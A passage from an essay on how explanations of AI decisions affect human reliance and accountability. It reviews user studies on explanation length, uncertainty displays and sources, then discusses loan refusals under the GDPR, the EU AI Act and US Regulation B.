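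In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with an app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

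The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody chose it when the app gave no explanation, but four people did when given empty explanations and four when given real ones. However, one of the supposedly empty explanations promised that the recommended meals would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad after receiving empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

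Poor explanations can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. People probably accept an empty reason more easily when they have no opinion of their own, as with a calorie calculation, than when they can look at the picture or listen to the song.

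Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested three amounts of information on 103 students in an online course. The students had graded their own essays and then received a grade based on other students' marks. One group saw only the grade. A second group also read that an algorithm had corrected the grade for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. A third group read this and saw the original marks and how the algorithm had adjusted them. The table shows each group's average trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6.

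| | Grade only | Grade and procedure | Grade, procedure and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade clearly lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students showed the most trust when they got a medium amount of information. The amount made no clear difference among the other students and had no overall effect across all of them. A refused loan applicant is more like the disappointed students than the others, so a short account of the procedure might raise her trust more than no explanation or a full breakdown would.

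But higher trust may not have been the better outcome. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Some students may also have seen the marks and had good reason to think the grade unfair. The study didn't test whether students trusted accurate grades more than inaccurate ones, so it can't show that the medium explanation produced more deserved trust. It also varied the kind of information along with the amount, so it only weakly supports a general rule that medium length is best.

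### Longer answers and stated confidence

Longer explanations can raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct, then used two measures to compare these estimates with the truth.

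Calibration error measures whether people's confidence is right on average. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands of similar confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − share of answers that were correct|

If someone is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, that group has a calibration error of 30 points. But if a system is correct 60% of the time, a person who says "60%" for every answer has no calibration error, even if she can't tell which answers are correct. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured how often people gave a correct answer a higher estimate than an incorrect one. This is the AUC measure used in the loan benchmarks, and guessing gives a score of 0.5.

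The models' internal probabilities were a fairly good guide, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. A further experiment varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. The long versions had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident after longer explanations, but their AUC was about the same with the long versions (0.54) as with the briefest (0.57).

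The extra words in longer explanations raised participants' confidence without improving their judgement, which favours short explanations to some extent. But most participants knew little about the subjects, so they may not have been able to use the detail. By contrast, a loan officer who reads that an applicant still owes £12,000 can check the figure.

Steyvers and colleagues also selected the cases where how sure or unsure the wording sounded matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

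However, their own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which of the other options is correct. The bank employee is in a better position because if she recognises a wrong refusal, she knows to approve the loan. She can also set a doubtful file aside and ask a colleague.

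How a system displays its uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on each word, darker where the model had been less sure of its choice.

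The shading made people agree with the AI more. They accepted an estimated 88.6% of its right answers and 57.3% of its wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% without the display. Both figures rose by about six points, so the gap between them stayed at about 31 points. A likely problem is that the shading reflects the model's confidence in its choice of words, not in the facts. A model may be uncertain whether to write "doctor" or "physician" without being uncertain about the medical facts, or it may be confident in every word of a false claim.

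Uncertainty scores for each step made people less likely to click on links or search the web. They still accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no scores, so the display may have replaced some checking without making their decisions worse. But they didn't finish significantly faster. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, perhaps because they often showed too little uncertainty, even for wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't limit the study to answers with accurate scores because they wanted to test the displays under realistic conditions.

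General warnings are easier to add, but the evidence that they work is weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They think it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail. For example, a loan officer who is told that the system often counts repaid debts as unpaid can check for that error.

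### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and source links separately. They asked 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Everyone saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

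| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the false answers often sounded more likely than the true ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. As in the bank example, overall accuracy improved but error detection got worse. People's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, averaging the results for right and wrong answers, while the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

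People's ratings of the explanations didn't help identify wrong answers. Without sources, they rated the justification at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who saw an explanation were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right, 71% of those who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. When it was wrong, the figures were 65% and 28%. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

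Sources were more useful because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong and had given sources, people found the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may exist because more careful participants were more likely to click. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links from language models.

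Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answers they accompanied. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally in three particular questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

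Shortening could remove this kind of clue. A one-line version of the Brazil explanation might mention only that Brazil has by far the largest population in South America. This is true and easy to read, but it leaves out the two numbers that show the answer is wrong. If a program shortens explanations by removing whatever fits badly with the conclusion, it will tend to remove the evidence readers need to see that an answer is wrong.

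Readers may also wrongly assume that an explanation shows how the AI reached its answer. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them thought at least some of its explanations did so fairly faithfully. The researchers treated the explanations only as arguments for the answers.

### Retrieved passages and written explanations

Two short aids can save people similar amounts of effort and have opposite effects on error detection. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had asked the AI for plausible mistakes. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked as most relevant to the fact, and a third saw an explanation by a language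 model.

The researchers report the times, accuracy and acceptance in the table. The last two rows are derived from those figures.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right facts accepted (derived) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
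| Wrong facts rejected (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

If a is the share of right facts that people accept and r is the share of wrong facts that they reject, then

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3r

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − r)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

r = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the AI explanation, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.40. The results are approximate because the calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong in each group. They agree with the researchers' comparison of accuracy on wrong facts, in which people did far worse with the explanation than with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the paragraphs (by 1.78).

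Out of 100 facts, 30 of them wrong, people would miss about 18 mistakes with the AI explanation, 8 with the full article and 6 with the paragraphs. Someone who looked only at the first two rows might still choose the explanation, because it is fastest and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. If the AI were right more than about 82% of the time and people behaved the same way, overall accuracy would be higher with the explanation than with the full article, although people would still miss three in five mistakes.

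With the paragraphs, people would also reject about 11 of the 70 right facts, compared with 6 with the full article and 1 with the explanation. The acceptance gap was about 65 points with either the paragraphs or the full article, and 39 with the explanation. Compared with the full article, the paragraphs therefore made people faster and more cautious, but probably no better at telling right facts from wrong ones.

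The difference between the two aids comes from who compares the fact with the article. Suppose the AI gives a study's location as Alberta, but the retrieved paragraphs describe birds in Scotland. The reader has to make the comparison herself and can easily see the conflict. With the explanation, a language model has already made the comparison, and she reads the result. Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, in which tools that gather information often help people, while tools that recommend decisions can make them less attentive to errors.

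The instructions to participants probably made the explanations more misleading than necessary. They said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but the researchers had told the language model to justify the answer. The model sometimes produced objections to wrong answers anyway, but participants mostly read one-sided arguments. Their trust was undeserved but reasonable, because they had been led to expect independent checks. An AI that looked for mistakes might have helped them much more.

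The explanation also raised trust in the AI that had supposedly extracted the facts, to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the paragraphs. People didn't trust the explanation itself any more than they trusted the other two aids. A bank that asks its staff whether they trust the explanations could therefore miss the effect the explanations have on trust in the recommendations.

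Accuracy was similar in all three groups when the fact was a single detail, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people were less accurate with the explanation than with the full article. They may also have been less accurate than with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. This is plausible because three paragraphs can confirm one detail but may not contain everything needed to check a list of five. For a loan, quoting the line of a credit report that shows a debt may work better than telling the employee that the applicant owes too much.

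### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives reasons why an answer may be right and reasons why it may be wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared two-sided explanations with four alternatives, using physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the reasoning but seldom solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

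| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support when they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgement. People who saw the full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted was 21 points with the trace, the same as with the two-sided explanation. Even the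 summary helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The researchers also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest with the two-sided explanation (40.9%), slightly higher with the full trace (41.9%), and highest with no explanation (47.3%).

Most of these differences are too small for a study of this size to establish. Each group made about 200 judgements. A 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly

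1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200)

where p₁ and p₂ are their shares of correct judgements. For the two-sided explanation and the answer alone, the difference is 6.6 points and the margin is 9.7. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 16. A study would need nearly 900 independent judgements per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 6.6 points.

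The data suggest that people with the full trace or the two-sided explanation did somewhat better than guessing. They also give some evidence that the trace and the one-sided argument made people accept more right answers, since the increases of about 14 or 15 points slightly exceed their margins of 13. But each person judged eight answers, which included the same four problems for everyone, so the judgements weren't independent and the real margins are probably wider. The study can't show which kind of explanation is best, or that the two-sided one makes people accept fewer wrong answers.

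People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide. They credited the one-sided argument most often (83% of the time) and the full trace least often (56.5%) with helping them understand how the AI reached its answer. But the argument could not have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 worked, because a different model wrote it afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

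Confusing traces may have served as a useful warning. When people said that a trace hadn't helped them understand, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. When they said it had helped, they accepted 87%, and 56% of their judgements were correct. With summaries, accuracy was almost the same in both cases (58% and 57%). Perhaps DeepSeek-R1's traces were more rambling on problems it got wrong, and the summaries made the confused reasoning look tidy. This is only a possibility, because these comparisons involve even fewer judgements than the main results.

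Two-sided explanations are still worth testing, although they aren't especially short. They could have up to 250 words for each side, while the one-sided argument was limited to 250 words in total. The case against an answer can also be too vague to help. For one correct answer, the model's counterargument was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make an error in the integration, which could be said of almost any calculation of that kind. The bank employee would learn equally little from a warning that the system's data might be out of date. She could phone the lender if she learned instead that the applicant reports having repaid the £12,000 debt and that the file contains no receipt.

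## What accountability requires of an explanation

An applicant who thinks the bank wrongly refused her a loan needs someone at the bank to answer for the decision, and someone outside it who can act if the answer is inadequate. A short explanation can help her with this even if it doesn't improve the bank employee's judgement. But it can also be true and easy to read and still be useless to her.

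### Who answers, and to whom

Applying Bovens's account of actors and forums to a refused loan means identifying who answers, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer isn't good enough. The bank, as the actor, answers to the applicant for one decision, to an auditor for its lending as a whole, and to a court for whatever the applicant claims was unlawful. The employee needs information about the system, but she is also part of the actor, because the refusal took effect only when she approved it.

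Finding the actor can be difficult. The bank may have bought a score from a credit agency, which may have built it with another company's model. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, in which each of the many people who contribute to a decision can blame the others. A letter that attributes the decision to "our system" doesn't show the applicant which company to ask.

| Who | What she needs to find out | What a short text can give her | What else she needs |
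|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why the bank refused, whether it had its facts right, what she could change | The main reasons and a change that would have helped | A copy of her data and a person who can reverse the decision |
| Employee | Whether this recommendation is sound | The most important fact and where it came from | The file, enough time and the authority to overrule |
| Auditor | Whether the bank treats all its applicants lawfully | Very little | The results for everyone, including people who got loans, and access to the system |
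| Court | Whether the bank broke a particular rule and whether its explanation is true | The bank's version of events | Evidence from the time of the decision and the power to demand it |

### Counterfactuals as legal explanations

The best-known legal argument for short explanations is that they help applicants understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Wachter and colleagues made this argument in 2017, when they proposed counterfactual explanations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had not yet taken effect, and they argued that it contained no binding right to have an individual decision explained. They suggested that companies give counterfactuals anyway.

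Suppose a letter tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment last spring. If she did pay on time, she knows exactly what to dispute, and if she didn't, she knows of a change that might help next time. Companies also have less reason to object to giving this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, because it reveals little about their algorithm and nothing about their other customers.

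A person does seem able to do all this without knowing how the system works inside, but a single counterfactual is a poor tool for finding mistakes. The bank refused Maya a loan because she scored 4 points and needed 5, and she got no points for income or debt. Suppose the debt is on her record by mistake, because she repaid it years ago. The bank tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with an income above £35,000. Maya can't raise her income, so she gives up. If she had known the bank was counting the debt, she could have sent a receipt, which would have raised her score to 6.

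Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and a second one about debt would have helped Maya. A copy of the facts the bank held about her would have helped more reliably, because she could have checked every one. An applicant who wants to contest a decision may need her data more than the reason for the decision.

They also accept that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to tell whether a system is biased, so it would be unfair to criticise their proposal for failing to satisfy an auditor.

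### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR, companies must give explanations that are both short and informative. Article 12 requires them to communicate in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Article 22 lets them contest such a decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. For years it was unclear how much companies had to tell people.

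The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to say more than it already had because its trade secrets were protected.

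The agency had given CK a score and a short, simple explanation that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that later took up the case, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual result was the opposite.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that it had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least these items:

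- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Its main argument was that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. So even when its system is complicated, a company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used.

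By the same argument, the Court found that a company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Under this reading, a forty-page reasoning trace would probably also fail as an explanation to an applicant, even if it were perfectly faithful.

The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, although it rests on a right they thought the GDPR did not contain. But the Court left the judgement to the Vienna court, and a letter that mentions only income wouldn't tell the applicant which other data the bank used, so the ruling isn't a general approval of two-sentence letters.

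Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

CK therefore has a right to a true explanation, but she may have to rely on someone else to establish that it is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check this herself. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It noted that she can check her personal data under a separate part of Article 15, and it required the agency to explain why its two results differed. This division of work seems sensible, but it was slow. The judgment came more than five years after the first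 ruling against the agency, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

### When an employee takes part in the decision

These rights cover decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an employee's involvement can reduce what the applicant may demand. A decision isn't solely automated if the employee weighs each refusal, but it may well be if she approves whatever the system recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Applicants have little way of knowing how much the employee relied on the system, so they may not know which rights they have.

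The EU's AI Act should partly close this gap. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers decisions that an organisation makes based on a high-risk system's output, so it applies even when a person makes the final decision. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system, which is the bank in the loan case, must provide these explanations. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

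Other articles deal with the employee's needs. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the company that supplies such a system to make it transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it.

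But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes. A bank could give its staff fluent explanations and a reminder about overreliance, and they could still accept most wrong refusals.

Most of this doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed the requirements for systems on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The delay covers Articles 13 and 14 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The regulation doesn't mention Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

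Whether an applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027 looks unsettled. She could argue that the list of high-risk systems already exists and that lawmakers could have delayed the article. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. A larger exception concerns high-risk systems already in use when those rules start to apply. The Act covers private operators of these systems only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its present system largely unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

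The right also needs a body that can enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some AI systems. The GDPR has established authorities and fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so for now it gives European applicants a better means of enforcement. That may change, because the European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on the remaining proposals is expected in the first half of 2027.

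### What American credit law requires

American law has long required short explanations of refused credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, normally give a lender 30 days to notify an applicant. The lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action* quotes the regulation's requirement that the reasons be specific and include the principal ones. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

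The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It cites no study to support this figure. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to tell her, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

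But the notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. The comment allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of telling the applicant that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough. Maya's notice could therefore contain only the words "income" and "amount of debt". This is even shorter than a counterfactual, and it doesn't tell her how much income would have been enough. But it names both factors, so she is more likely to notice the mistake about her debt than with the letter about income alone.

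The comment describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors where she falls furthest short. The average can come from all applicants, or from those who only just passed.

These methods can rank the same reasons in opposite orders. Suppose that 70% of the bank's applicants earn more than £35,000, that 90% meet each of the other four conditions, and that the conditions are independent. Income is worth 3 points and low debt is worth 2. Maya got no points for either, so her shortfall from each average in the table equals the average itself.

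| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for low debt | Maya's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2.10 | 1.80 | Income |
| Applicants who scored exactly 5 | 0.41 | 1.75 | Debt |

The averages for income differ so much because people with good incomes usually pass easily. Most people who barely pass have low incomes, like Maya, and make up for it on other factors. With the second method, a bank could decide that income was hardly a reason. The comment also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method, which leaves lenders a lot of freedom when the two methods give different reasons.

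The rule becomes harder to follow when the lender uses a language model. If the applicant's postcode affected the recommendation but the reasoning trace doesn't mention it, a notice based on a summary of the trace won't describe all the factors the system used, and the lender would break the rule without knowing it.

According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders who use AI or other complex algorithms must give applicants specific reasons, just as other lenders must. It also stated that not understanding one's own system is no defence. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it isn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

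The duty to give reasons still applies after the withdrawal, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning what any of them concluded. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final. Applicants can still sue, and a court can award an individual her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But they have lost an official statement that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to give reasons, which European applicants have had since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

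### True reasons and hidden patterns

A bank can give every applicant a true reason and still discriminate. Suppose its employees overlook a missed payment by a man but refuse women who have missed one. Each refused woman receives a letter that correctly mentions her missed payment. To discover the problem, she would have to know about men with the same record who got loans. She could not learn that from a list of reasons or a counterfactual about the payment.

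A rule can also affect groups differently even when the bank applies it to everyone equally. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and the rule excludes 100 people in the first group and 300 in the second, perhaps because more of the second group rent. The approval rates are therefore 90% and 70%. The bank gives "length of residence" as the reason in all 400 refusal letters, and this is accurate in every case.

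Even someone who collected every refusal letter couldn't calculate these rates, because people who get loans don't receive one. An auditor also needs records of approvals and some way of telling which group each applicant belongs to. In the US, the bank may not know applicants' groups. According to the copy of Regulation B that Lexaris hosts, lenders must collect information about race for certain home loans but may not ask for it for most other loans. In the EU, the July 2026 regulation lets companies process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But it doesn't require them to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

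Whether anyone has to answer for such a pattern is now disputed in the US. Regulation B used to support disparate-impact claims, which challenge policies that harm a protected group without a legitimate business reason, whatever the lender intended. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau removed these provisions effective 21 July 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau argues that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that this phrase doesn't refer to an action's effects. The Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged.

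On 29 October 2026, two organisations filed the second lawsuit over the new rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) argues that discrimination persists and that AI sometimes disguises it.

If the rule stands, applicants will no longer be able to rely on unequal results under this statute. They will have to show that the lender treated them differently because of who they are. Statistics could still help them show this, but the notice will matter more than before. It is badly suited to this purpose because a lender is unlikely to list an applicant's ethnicity as a principal reason for its decision.

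### Whether people can use the notices

The laws rely on people to understand a short explanation and act on it, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, the participants played the lender, not the applicant. Kizilcec's students did receive real grades, but that study measured trust, and people who trust the process more may be less likely to complain.

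CK's case shows how little an explanation may achieve by itself. She noticed that the explanation didn't fit the decision, but she needed an authority, several courts and an expert to get any further. Most people wouldn't go through this over a phone contract. So a bank that gets few complaints about its letters can't conclude that the letters are good.

A useful study would give different kinds of notice to people who have actually been refused credit, including some notices based on a file with an error. Researchers could record how many people find the error, know whom to contact and do so, and how many later get a loan. They should also ask what people believe the notice covers, because an applicant who reads "income" and "amount of debt" may conclude that nothing else counted, and the law doesn't require the bank to correct her.

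### A short notice with a full record behind it

If a short text is enough for the applicant but the auditor needs far more, the bank could send the applicant a notice and keep a full record for anyone with the right to investigate.

A good argument for this arrangement is that explanations take time and effort to produce and can expose trade secrets, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe. The law therefore doesn't demand an explanation for every human decision. By their account, it generally demands one when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be useful (for instance, because someone could correct it or compensate the victim), and there is some reason to suspect an error. They suggest holding AI systems to roughly the same standard for now.

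Their third condition is difficult for applicants to meet, because they may need an explanation before they have grounds for suspicion. An inexpensive notice to every applicant can supply these grounds, as it did for CK, and a full investigation can follow in the few cases that need one. But the bank has to prepare for this in advance. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people can often explain a decision afterwards, although not always accurately, whereas an AI system can do so only if its designers made it store the necessary information. However, an engineer can rerun an AI system on the same facts, which isn't possible with a loan officer.

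The record therefore has to contain more than a reasoning trace, which may omit an influence such as the postcode. To test for such an influence, an auditor needs the applicant's file exactly as the system received it and the same version of the system. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so she may need to repeat the test many times. If the bank rents its model from an AI company, the company may have retired that model before the audit. The record should also include the letter and what the employee did, and it has to cover approvals as well as refusals.

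Existing laws require parts of such a record. Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications and related documents, normally for 25 months after they notify a consumer. From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Banks have to follow the record-keeping rules of financial law instead. Elsewhere, an auditor who comes a year later could find the logs gone. Longer storage increases the risk to privacy, because the record holds sensitive information about people who may never complain, and the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than necessary.

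A record is also useless for accountability if nobody reads it. An auditor could compare a random sample of letters with the record. If a share q of the letters are false and she checks n of them, the probability that she finds at least one false letter is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the letters are false, a sample of 60 gives her about a 95% chance of finding one, however many thousands the bank sent. Checking a sample takes less work than investigating every refusal, and it gives the bank a reason to write truthful letters even when applicants don't complain. But it only works if she can recognise a false letter. A bank that chooses the most flattering of several true reasons would pass, unless it had to commit beforehand to a method for choosing them.

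A notice backed by a full record serves the applicant, the auditor and the court much better than a notice or a record alone, provided the applicant also gets her data and a person to contact. It helps the employee much less, since he has to decide before anyone sends a notice and seldom has time to read a full record.

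## Designs that let users control or work for the detail

Some designers try to help people like the bank employee by letting the length of an explanation vary. They let her open more detail when she wants it, leave part of the work to her, or have the system decide how much to show. These designs all assume things about how people behave, and researchers have tested some of those assumptions.

### Showing more on request

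Progressive disclosure means showing a short explanation first and more detail when the user asks for it. The bank's screen might read "Refuse: high debt and a missed payment", with one button that lists the debts and another that opens the credit report. The design relies on people being able to tell from the short explanation when they need more detail.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed this approach for AI systems after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was by adding up scores for individual words. One version showed a gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word according to its score. Before using them, 74 people expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split evenly over which they would rather use. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred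 the plain gauge thought it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which scored each word separately. The colours also let users see mistakes that weren't visible from the gauge alone.

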